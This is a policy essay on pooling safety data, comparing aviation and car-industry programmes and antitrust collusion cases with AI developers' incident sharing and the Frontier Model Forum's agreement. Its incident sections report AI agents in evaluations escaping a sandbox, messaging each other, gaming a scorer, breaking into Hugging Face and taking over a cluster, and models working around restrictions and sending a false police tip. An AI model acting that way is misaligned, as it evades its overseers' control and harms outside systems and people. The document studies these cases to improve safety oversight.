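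Each airline still owns the data it submits, and no other member can access it directly. MITRE removes names from the staff reports and combines them with flight recordings, radar tracks and weather records to reconstruct what happened on a flight. Members have agreed that ASIAS may use the results only for safety and not to punish anyone.

Since 2010, the airlines have also received benchmarks that compare each airline's record with the group average. An airline might learn that its aircraft set off ground-proximity warnings at one airport twice as often as average. It could then review its training or approach procedures without knowing which competitors had done better.

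An average reveals much more about each member of a small group than of a large one. Suppose three AI developers report 4, 6 and 20 attempted escapes per million test runs. The average is 10, so the first developer can work out that the other two average 13. With only two members, each could calculate the other's exact figure. A custodian serving half a dozen AI developers should probably wait until several have reported, then tell each one only whether it falls in the better or worse half.

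### What ASIAS changed, and what it did not

The program's first study looked at ground-proximity warnings that pilots considered wrong or too cautious. Pilots who hear many such warnings may start to ignore real ones. In 2009 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of airlines, manufacturers and government, adopted three safety measures based on the study. At Denver, a decade of work on the risk of collisions between arriving aircraft ended in 2022 with a new approach path to one runway, angled slightly to keep aircraft apart. According to ASIAS, the first measures based entirely on its data, without an earlier accident or incident to prompt them, date from 2014.

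These accounts come from the organisations that run the program. They list changes made rather than crashes prevented, and nobody can count the collisions that would otherwise have happened at Denver. Still, the accounts describe specific problems that a single airline would have struggled to see in its own data.

In 2007, the year ASIAS began, CAST reported an 83 per cent fall in fatal airline accidents in the United States. Supporters of data sharing sometimes cite this much larger figure, but ASIAS was too new to have caused the fall. CAST had worked to reduce fatal accidents after a White House commission called for a large reduction in 1997, following two crashes that killed 340 people in 1996.

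CAST had achieved much of this by studying the causes of accidents and agreeing on voluntary measures. NASA's reports may have helped, but NASA had been collecting them for 20 years when CAST started, so they cannot easily explain why accidents fell in that decade. Airlines were also buying newer aircraft with better warning equipment. The sources use different measures of the decline. ASIAS refers to the rate of fatal accidents, while McCollum quotes a MITRE manager on the risk of death, which also depends on how many people each accident kills.

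The pool can also miss a danger that its members have not yet encountered. ASIAS studied the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, had killed everyone on board. Both aircraft belonged to foreign airlines, and the pool holds data mainly from American flights. Members of an AI pool limited to American developers would similarly learn little from failures of Chinese models.

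### Carmakers match their equipment with police records

Eight carmakers and the US Department of Transportation started the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) in 2018 to find out how well automatic emergency braking works on real roads. Carmakers know which of their cars have the system but do not know about every crash, and police reports often don't show what equipment a car had. Each carmaker therefore sends its equipment records to MITRE, which matches them with police reports from participating states.

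The first study, in 2022, found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic braking had about half as many front-to-rear crashes, according to PARTS's *Largest Government-Automaker Study Shows Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking*. The second covered more than twice as many vehicle models. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reported that it used data on 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. Automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 46 per cent in cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and by 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023, according to WardsAuto. MITRE found that braking systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars by only 9 per cent.

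The increase from 46 to 52 per cent suggests that the technology improved, although newer cars may also differ in other ways. A third study, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), examined crashes in which people were hurt. Staff from nine car companies contributed, and a General Motors employee and a government official co-led the group that worked on its methods. The companies therefore helped to measure their own products, but they did not control what the police recorded.

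PARTS asks its members for less sensitive data than aviation programs do. Carmakers report which cars have automatic brakes, which admits no fault, and the more embarrassing crash data comes from the police. AI developers could similarly tell a custodian which safeguards each model ran with, and the custodian could compare that list with incidents recorded by outsiders. The results would be much less precise for now, because PARTS had more than 21 million crashes to work with, while the public record of AI incidents is tiny by comparison and mostly omits the model's settings.

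### Who records AI incidents

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuous, usually voluntary exchange in which companies give and receive warnings. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a defined kind of event. Incident response means stopping the event and repairing the damage, which is mainly the responsibility of the company concerned.

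The Forum, which runs an exchange among its members (covered in a later section), warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum represents large developers, which have an obvious interest in narrow reporting duties, but the FAA's failure in 1975 supports its case for keeping the exchange separate from the regulator. A reporting duty is still useful because a company that doesn't want to share information can stay out of a voluntary exchange.

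Existing systems for AI incidents do different jobs, and none works like NASA's.

| System | Who files | What it records | Who can read it | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, usually by submitting a news report | The event, the companies involved, who suffered harm, and links to coverage | Everyone | More than 1,000 incidents by 2025 |
| OECD reporting framework | Nobody files directly; it is a template for governments and others | 29 criteria, covering the system, the harm and its context | Depends on who adopts it | None of its own |
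| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers must; the public may | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved | State officials, who may pass reports to other authorities | No official count yet |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No public count |

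The AI Incident Database began in 2020. Its editors can group several articles about one event under a single entry, but they will probably never learn of an incident that no journalist or company makes public. This excludes most near misses, which provide much of the value of NASA's collection. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is working on how to compare cases between countries, which officials could do if governments all asked for the same details. It also runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news coverage and so, like the database, depends on what is already public.

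California's law, in force since January 2026, gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies and members of the public can file reports through a confidential portal run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The text reproduced by Counsel Stack exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Rival developers cannot read them and will see only the state's yearly summary, which removes names and combines cases. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

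The European reports, too, are confidential and go to regulators. Neither law gives one developer's engineers a timely way to learn what went wrong at another, and neither was meant to. But a company that has filed its report may feel that it has done enough.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in that OpenAI's models carried out in July 2026 shows how much depends on who receives a warning. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack software. Each model ran as an agent, working through long computer tasks on its own in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that was supposed to have no internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. They escaped through a service OpenAI used to supply them with software packages.

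The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its accompanying technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | In training, agents left each other messages and reached the internet | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board; they let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
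| 5–6 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the package service, and told its maker about the flaw | OpenAI's security staff and the maker, JFrog |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected an intruder it could not identify |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The public |
| 20 July | The two companies matched their evidence | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
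| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts | The public |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

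### What rivals could have learned sooner

By late May, enough was known to warn other developers that agents in separate sandboxes had used a shared package service to exchange messages and get online. Any rival whose test agents installed software in a similar way could then have looked for similar messages and checked its connections. Under a 10-day reporting limit like the FAA's, the warning would have reached a custodian by about 5 June, five weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Instead, the other developers learned of the danger in late July, when the public did.

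A custodian could have passed on the sighting only if somebody at OpenAI had recognised it as worth reporting. OpenAI says that even in early July the leaders of its incident response did not grasp the existence or meaning of the message board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had come across it in June. A custodian might still have helped OpenAI, because an outside analyst who read the May and June reports together could have noticed that the same behaviour was recurring.

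A second chance to share came on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files until 20 July, after an alert about its own network. Hugging Face then told OpenAI that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face already had that name on 16 July and had put it into a pool like those the banks use, OpenAI could have recognised it at once and might have stopped the tests before 19 July, when agents gained full control of one of its research clusters.

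Hugging Face also had difficulty responding to the attack. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It instead used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. OpenAI later gave the company access to models for defensive work (OpenAI, 2026). A pool could arrange such access for its members before they need it, but no incident database would have solved this problem at the time.

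OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. A state official told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law. But even if a broader law had required OpenAI to file a report in June, other developers would not have read about it until January 2027, and then without names.

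### Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July Anthropic announced that some of its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which may well have prompted Anthropic to look. If it did, a warning in early June might have prompted the same search almost two months earlier.

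Anthropic's models attacked real targets without having broken out of anything. They had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they believed the targets were part of the test. A later search of 481 million transcripts found four such cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The partner's name is therefore among the most useful facts for other developers that buy its tests, but a company's contract may forbid sharing the name, and publishing it could ruin the partner. A custodian could instead contact the partner's other customers privately.

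On 9 October Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude, its main model family, had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI's agents had done something similar on a much larger scale. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

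In July, a small Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The police treated it as spam, but they called the two months it took Anthropic to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The incident hardly matters on its own, and NASA's analysts receive reports of incidents this minor every day. But a custodian that received it in July, alongside OpenAI's reports, would have had evidence that models from two competing companies treated restrictions as obstacles to get around.

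### Which fields to leave out

Much of what rivals needed to know about the break-in had little to do with OpenAI's commercial plans. OpenAI's published accounts contain both, so they are a fair test of how a custodian could separate the two.

| Field | Entry for the break-in | What it gives away commercially |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A hacking test that included impossible tasks | Very little |
| Permissions | Agents could install software through a shared service | Very little |
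| Failed barrier | The service let agents exchange messages and reach the internet | Little, once the supplier has fixed the flaw |
| Delay | About eight weeks from the first sighting to the shutdown | No plans, though it is embarrassing |
| Model | An unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | The size of models in development |
| Effort and scores | How long agents worked and how many tasks they solved | Running costs and future abilities |
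| Effect on development | OpenAI's largest planned training run of its kind was on hold | How late the next model may be |

The last entry is the riskiest, for the same reason as the remark about a March launch in the earlier example. OpenAI announced publicly in August that the run was on hold, which is different from telling two competitors in private.

METR's experience suggests that a record can remain useful after its sensitive parts are removed. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI removed some quantities from METR's report and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. METR paraphrased other passages and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

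The limits on METR's investigation mattered more. OpenAI restricted it to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own handling of the incident, so METR's report does not examine why staff failed to act on the warnings in May. Everything known about that delay comes from OpenAI. METR also admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for investigators to have much wider access, including interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved.

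Legal liability gives companies a stronger reason than embarrassment to keep such records to themselves. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A pool entry from May describing agents that had reached the internet would help the state's case, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely have considered that risk before approving the entry.

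The FAA's bargain offers a way around this, because it protects the person who reports and applies only before an accident. An AI version could let an engineer write directly to a custodian within 10 days of seeing something odd, without asking the company's lawyers. Regulators would agree not to penalise the engineer or the company for an honest mistake disclosed in the report. Congress or the states would have to pass a law to keep the report out of private lawsuits. This protection would also end once an accident happened, so it would have covered the messages in May but not the break-in in July.

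## Carmakers that colluded over emission controls

A pool can also hold safety back. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big four American carmakers and their trade association over their joint work on smog control. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for colluding with Daimler over diesel exhaust cleaning. In both cases, engineers from competing companies had met for years, as those from AI developers might, to work on a problem that harmed the public. The authorities accepted much of that cooperation but objected to agreements about when to fit a device or how well it should work.

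### The smog agreement of 1955

By the early 1950s researchers had established that cars were a major source of smog. On 1 July 1955 the carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution-control devices. They also promised to exchange all their technical data on the devices through a committee of the Automobile Manufacturers Association. The federal judge Real (1973) wrote in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* that, as a further condition, no company could publish its data or offer a finished device to the public unless all the others agreed.

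If Ford had perfected an emission-control device, it would have needed the consent of General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors before announcing it. They had reason to refuse, because the devices cost buyers up to $50 each, according to Time's *Autos*, and did nothing a driver would notice. Once one company sold a working device, California could also more easily require the others to fit one.

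The Justice Department accused the companies of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing the devices. Fifteen states made similar charges the next year. In the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), the states alleged that the carmakers agreed in 1961 not to fit positive crankcase ventilation outside California until the 1963 model year. When gases leak past the pistons, this system feeds them back into the engine to be burned. The states claimed that the companies could have fitted it nationally a year earlier and that some had been willing to. In late 1962 and 1963 the carmakers allegedly agreed to hold back an improved version that California's pollution board had signalled it would require.

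The states also accused the carmakers of acting together against outside inventors by assessing their patents jointly and insisting that an inventor who licensed a device to one company give the others equally good terms. Normally, an inventor with a good device would hope that Ford and Chrysler would bid against each other for it. Time reported that W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry had both developed exhaust controls, which Detroit rejected in favour of its own.

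### What the courts never decided

The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and no court has found that they conspired. A grand jury investigated for 18 months and returned no indictment, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. The government and the carmakers then spent eight months negotiating a consent decree, a settlement that a court issues as an order, and the judge approved it in October 1969. States and cities wanted the decree to include an admission of liability, which would have helped them claim triple damages, but the companies refused to settle on those terms.

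The states and cities sued anyway and asked the court to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to old cars at their own expense. Real assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to some delay, but dismissed 34 suits in 1973 because antitrust law exists to restore competition, not to clean the air. Competition had already returned, and the plaintiffs had told Real that the carmakers were "now competing like crazy". An appeals court ruled against 22 states in 1976, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

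So nobody knows how much smog the agreement caused, if any. The delay alleged for 1961 was one model year, and the plaintiffs did not ask Real to find that the companies had slowed the development of any particular device. The case is better evidence of which terms worry the authorities. Real wrote that the agreement to cross-license patents was not illegal in itself.

The original decree barred the companies from exchanging confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to a summary of Curtis (1981) in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*. Chrysler had complained in 1969 that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution, and the government later partly accepted that view. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment*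 (1982) expressly allowed lawful joint research, but still forbade the companies from agreeing to delay emission-control devices or to withhold individual statements from regulators. The companies also had to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement with another manufacturer that restricted publicity about their research or provided for joint valuation of outsiders' patents.

An AI pool may have good reason to delay publication. If a developer shares a jailbreak that works on four companies' models, the others can fairly ask it not to publish the prompt until they have had time to fix their models. A fixed period, perhaps 30 days, would be enough for that. A rule requiring every member's consent before anyone publishes the attack or releases a new safeguard would be much closer to the 1955 agreement, because the slowest company could hold back the rest.

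### Ten litres of AdBlue

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Carmakers can remove most of them by spraying AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust, where it helps turn them into nitrogen and water. The method is called selective catalytic reduction, and the law firm Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion* puts the reduction at 90 per cent. Each car carries AdBlue in a separate tank, and in some driving conditions a larger dose cleans the exhaust better but empties the tank sooner.

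Engineers from Audi, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and Volkswagen discussed these systems at technical meetings nicknamed the "circles of five", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish version of its official summary, reports that they agreed on 25 June 2009 to fit cars for the European market with small AdBlue tanks that would last 10,000 kilometres. The companies assumed that a car would use 0.8 to 1 litre of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres, so most cars would need a tank of 8 to 10 litres.

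Those figures left a company little room to clean its exhaust more thoroughly. If its engineers raised the dose to 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres, a 10-litre tank would run dry after about 6,700 kilometres, and the company would need a 15-litre tank to keep the agreed range. Smaller tanks saved weight, fuel and space, but each company could have weighed those advantages for itself, and buyers could have chosen between a cleaner car and one that needed fewer refills.

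The three groups also signalled to each other that they would not aim to clean emissions better than the law required. They exchanged the tank sizes, ranges and expected AdBlue use of individual models, and discussed whether to sell cars that met new limits before the limits took effect. They did not coordinate prices, costs or quantities. The Commission had never before treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, described the case as "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong", according to Cyprus Mail's *Volkswagen and BMW fined 1 bln by EU* (2021).

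The companies never carried out the agreement on tanks. They fitted much larger tanks than they had discussed, and at a meeting in October 2014 they acknowledged that they could not agree on one size. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* stresses that BMW put two tanks in most of its vehicles. BMW was still fined, because the Commission classed the conduct as a restriction by object, whatever its effects. The Commission did not decide whether the cars met emission standards or cleaned better than the standards required. The decision is therefore good evidence of collusion, which all three companies admitted, but it does little to show that the collusion made the air dirtier.

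### Daimler reports the cartel

EACCNY's *Antitrust*, a business group's copy of the Commission's announcement, gives the fines.

| Company | Reduction for cooperating | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Daimler | 100 per cent | None (about €727 million without immunity) |
| Volkswagen group | 45 per cent | €502 million |
| BMW | None | €373 million |

The Commission also cut each company's fine by 20 per cent because the type of case was new, and by a further 10 per cent for settling. It had also accused them of colluding over particle filters for petrol cars, but dropped that charge for lack of evidence.

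Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi completed their purchase of HERE on 4 December 2015, which gave them an approved pool for maps. Five days later, Daimler told the Commission about its talks with BMW and Volkswagen on exhaust systems. Volkswagen applied for leniency seven months after that.

Members of an AI pool should expect similar behaviour from each other. If a safety meeting leads to an illegal agreement, the first company to report it may escape a fine of hundreds of millions of euros by handing over its notes. Every member therefore has a reason to object immediately and have its objection recorded in the minutes.

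### The parts of the talks that were lawful

Because the case was novel, the Commission's competition department also told the companies which parts of their cooperation it would not pursue. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter dated the same day as the fines, lists eight such parts. The right-hand column adds a rough equivalent for an AI pool.

| What the carmakers did | Why it raised no concern | AI equivalent |
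|---|---|---|
| Developed AdBlue dosing software together | Each company adapted it separately to its own models | Shared software for running tests |
| Focused joint research on liquid systems | Each company could still develop and sell other technologies | Joint research on one kind of safeguard |
| Standardised the filler neck | Any bottle or pump would fit, with no apparent loss of cleaning | A common format for incident reports |
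| Wrote joint specifications for parts | They set minimum quality, and anyone could demand more | A minimum set of tests |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could make one product for every car | Rules for checking test questions |
| Discussed warnings to refill the tank | Buyers do not seem to choose cars for their warnings | Common severity labels for jailbreaks |
| Discussed a network of refill points | Drivers needed one, and companies shared demand data only in anonymised, aggregated form | Pooled estimates of the demand for outside testers |
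| Prepared a joint position on future laws | They could use it only to influence legislation | A joint reply to a government consultation |

The letter gives the department's view and is not a formal decision, but few documents set out the limits for a technical pool so precisely. The filler neck and the tank size are both dimensions of the same container, but only standardizing the tank size limits how much AdBlue a car can use between refills. A standard neck makes refilling easier and leaves each company free to clean its exhaust as well as it likes.

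The joint specifications for parts differ from the emissions understanding in a similar way, because companies could exceed the specifications but had assured each other that they would not do better than the emission limits required. AI developers could agree that each will ask its models at least 300 questions about dangerous pathogens, and a cautious developer could then ask 1,000. If they assured each other that 300 was enough and nobody would do more, the minimum would become a maximum. Engineers could make that mistake without meaning harm, since one company's extra testing makes the others look careless and may lead a regulator to ask more of everyone.

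### Silence about recycling

On 1 April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their European trade association, ACEA, about €458 million over the recycling of old cars. The same day Britain's competition authority imposed fines of more than £77 million for similar conduct, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission and CMA issue fines in end-of-life vehicles recycling cartel settlements*.

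The European case covered 2002 to 2017. Carmakers agreed not to pay the firms that dismantle old cars, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels fines manufacturers EUR 458m over car recycling cartel*. They also agreed not to compete in advertising how much of a car could be recycled, and to keep quiet about the recycled material in new ones. A carmaker gains little from building a more recyclable car if it can't tell customers about it, and Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025) explains that the agreements reduced the pressure on each company to do more than the law required.

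Carsifu's *VW, Stellantis and other carmakers hit with US$495mil EU cartel fine* (2025) reported that ACEA organised meetings and contacts between the companies. ACEA was fined along with them. Mercedes-Benz, formerly Daimler, again reported the cartel and avoided a €35 million fine, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million*.

The recycling case is relevant to how an AI pool handles test scores. A custodian can keep members' scores confidential, as MITRE does for airlines, but each developer should remain free to publish its own. If members promised not to advertise their scores, customers could not reward the safest model, and its developer would have less reason to stay ahead.

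### Boilers and plastic pipes

Another danger is that companies may use safety standards to keep a competitor out. The US Supreme Court dealt with two such cases in the 1980s. Both involved private bodies outside the car industry whose technical rules strongly influenced what customers could buy.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) was about a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market when Hydrolevel, a newcomer, won an important customer with a version that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive, who was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the Society's boiler code, helped draft a letter asking the Society whether a time delay was acceptable. The Society passed the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, who had helped plan it. The chairman wrote a reply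 suggesting that such devices could be dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

Hydrolevel sued, and the Court held the Society liable. The Society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, but its volunteers had appeared to speak with its authority. The Court reasoned that liability would encourage such bodies to supervise the people who act in their name.

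*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned pipes that protect electrical wiring. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic pipe and wanted the code to permit it. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal went to a vote at the Association's annual meeting in 1980. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipe, joined other steel companies in recruiting 230 people to become members and vote against it. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

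Allied Tube argued that its conduct was protected as lawful lobbying because governments relied on the code. The Court disagreed because a private association whose voters include market participants is not a legislature. It let stand a jury's award of $3.8 million, before tripling, for sales that Indian Head lost through the code's influence on the market. The steel companies may have had a valid safety concern, because burning PVC gives off toxic gas. They were free to present evidence of that danger to an impartial panel, but not to pack the meeting with their own voters.

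A shared evaluation suite could gain similar influence if governments or large customers required a pass. Suppose a small developer protects its model with an unusual filter, and a customer asks the pool whether the filter meets the pool's standard. If a rival's employee writes the answer, the pool has repeated the Society's mistake, and under *Hydrolevel* it may have to pay damages. Independent experts should handle such questions, and the small developer should be able to appeal.

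### Signs that a safety pool has become collusive

These cases suggest six things to look for in an AI pool. The smog entries are allegations that no court tested.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | What it would look like in an AI pool |
|---|---|---|
| Members need each other's consent to release or announce an improvement | Smog devices | Nobody may launch a better safeguard until all members have it |
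| Members assure each other that they will do no more than the minimum | AdBlue | Developers agree that no one will test beyond the shared suite |
| Members exchange details of each other's future products | AdBlue | Scores or launch dates for named, unreleased models |
| Members agree to tell customers or regulators less | Smog devices, recycling | A ban on publishing one's own scores or reporting separately to a regulator |
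| Members act jointly against suppliers | Smog patents, car dismantlers | A common limit on what developers pay outside red teams |
| A member helps to decide whether a competitor's product is acceptable | Boilers, plastic pipes | A developer's employee rules on a rival's safeguards |

A pool could show one of these signs and still be lawful, particularly if a restriction is brief and the members need it to share safely. The first two are the most serious for safety, because they stop a company from protecting the public better than its rivals do. An American court might also condemn an agreement to delay safeguards as per se illegal. (A later section covers recent allegations against AI developers.)

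Outsiders can check for some of the signs by reading a pool's contract, which should say who votes, who may publish and who needs permission for what. The contract is less likely to contain the assurances and product details. The carmakers exchanged those at meetings that also covered filler necks and dosing software, and the Commission learned of the exchanges only after Daimler came forward. An AI pool should therefore have an antitrust lawyer at its technical meetings, with the authority to stop a discussion, and keep minutes that a regulator can inspect.

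## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

AI developers already pool some safety information under an agreement that lawyers helped to design. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell each other about weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities in their most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum as a non-profit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, says in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations and has a policy against lobbying.

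The founders wanted the Forum to set up trusted channels for safety information, but 20 months passed before the members signed an agreement. For about a year of that time, the Forum worked with the companies' experts and lawyers on the scope of the exchange and its legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It also tried easier exchanges, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on the misuse of its models. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little in these exchanges, since both were publishing the material anyway.

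### What members may share, and why

The agreement covers three kinds of information. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, or stop it working as intended | A prompt that gets several models to write malware |
| Threats | Attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it | The internet addresses from which a criminal group is trying to steal a model |
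| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | A test in which a model guided beginners through a difficult step in growing a pathogen |

The members limited the exchange to serious risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The agreement does not cover lesser problems, such as a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

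Reports on capabilities carry the most commercial risk. If a company reports that its unreleased model has a capability no earlier model had, its rivals learn what it is about to sell. The Forum has not said publicly whether members may report on unreleased models.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with a report. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security. A member may, for example, use a shared jailbreak to improve its safeguards, write new tests, or generate training data that closes a known safety gap. Its sales team may not use the jailbreak to win customers from the company that shared it. The carmakers in Data for Road Safety adopted a similar rule, and AI developers would have similar trouble enforcing it. Once a company has trained a model on shared jailbreaks, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the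 training made the model more useful as well as safer.

The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not the text. The Forum says its systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Outsiders do not know whether recipients can see which company sent a report, whether the Forum's staff read the reports or just pass them on, or what happens to a member that misuses one. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary and has not mentioned any minimum contribution, so members may be able to receive reports without sharing their own.

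### What members say they have exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, requests that can serve honest or harmful purposes. For example, a network administrator and a thief might both ask how to find unprotected computers on a company's network. A developer can use a set of such prompts to check whether its model refuses too many honest users or helps too many dishonest ones.

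These are useful things to share, and the jailbreak collections suggest that members share more than general advice. But the Forum has not said how many jailbreaks the collections contain or how many each member contributed. In May it reported that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, without describing any.

Nobody outside the Forum seems to have counted or audited the exchanges. In *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". The Forum's *Publications* page lists no audit. An inspector general counted the participants contributing to the government's cyber exchange and found few. Without similar figures for the Forum, outsiders can't tell how much its members share.

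The Forum could release yearly totals for each category without naming the contributors or describing the findings. It could also disclose how many members contributed and how often a report led to a fix. An outside auditor could check these figures against the Forum's records without publishing any jailbreaks.

Outsiders can inspect a newer joint product, a method for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score each jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A short prompt that anyone can paste in to get working attack code should therefore rate much higher than a long conversation that extracts a textbook explanation.

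Common ratings would help a pool tell valuable contributions from junk, which the Cyber Threat Alliance tried to do with points. They also leave each developer free to decide how quickly to repair its own model. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

### Two accounts of sharing on distillation

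Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is harder to handle than jailbreaks. Companies often do it legitimately with their own models, but American developers object when an outside company does it on a large scale, against their terms of service. Meserole testified that the new model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. If its developer releases it for anyone to download, criminals can use those abilities without jailbreaking anything.

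Developers have good reason to share information about model copying, because someone copying a model can spread the work over thousands of accounts at several companies, each of which may see only a modest amount of unusual traffic. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

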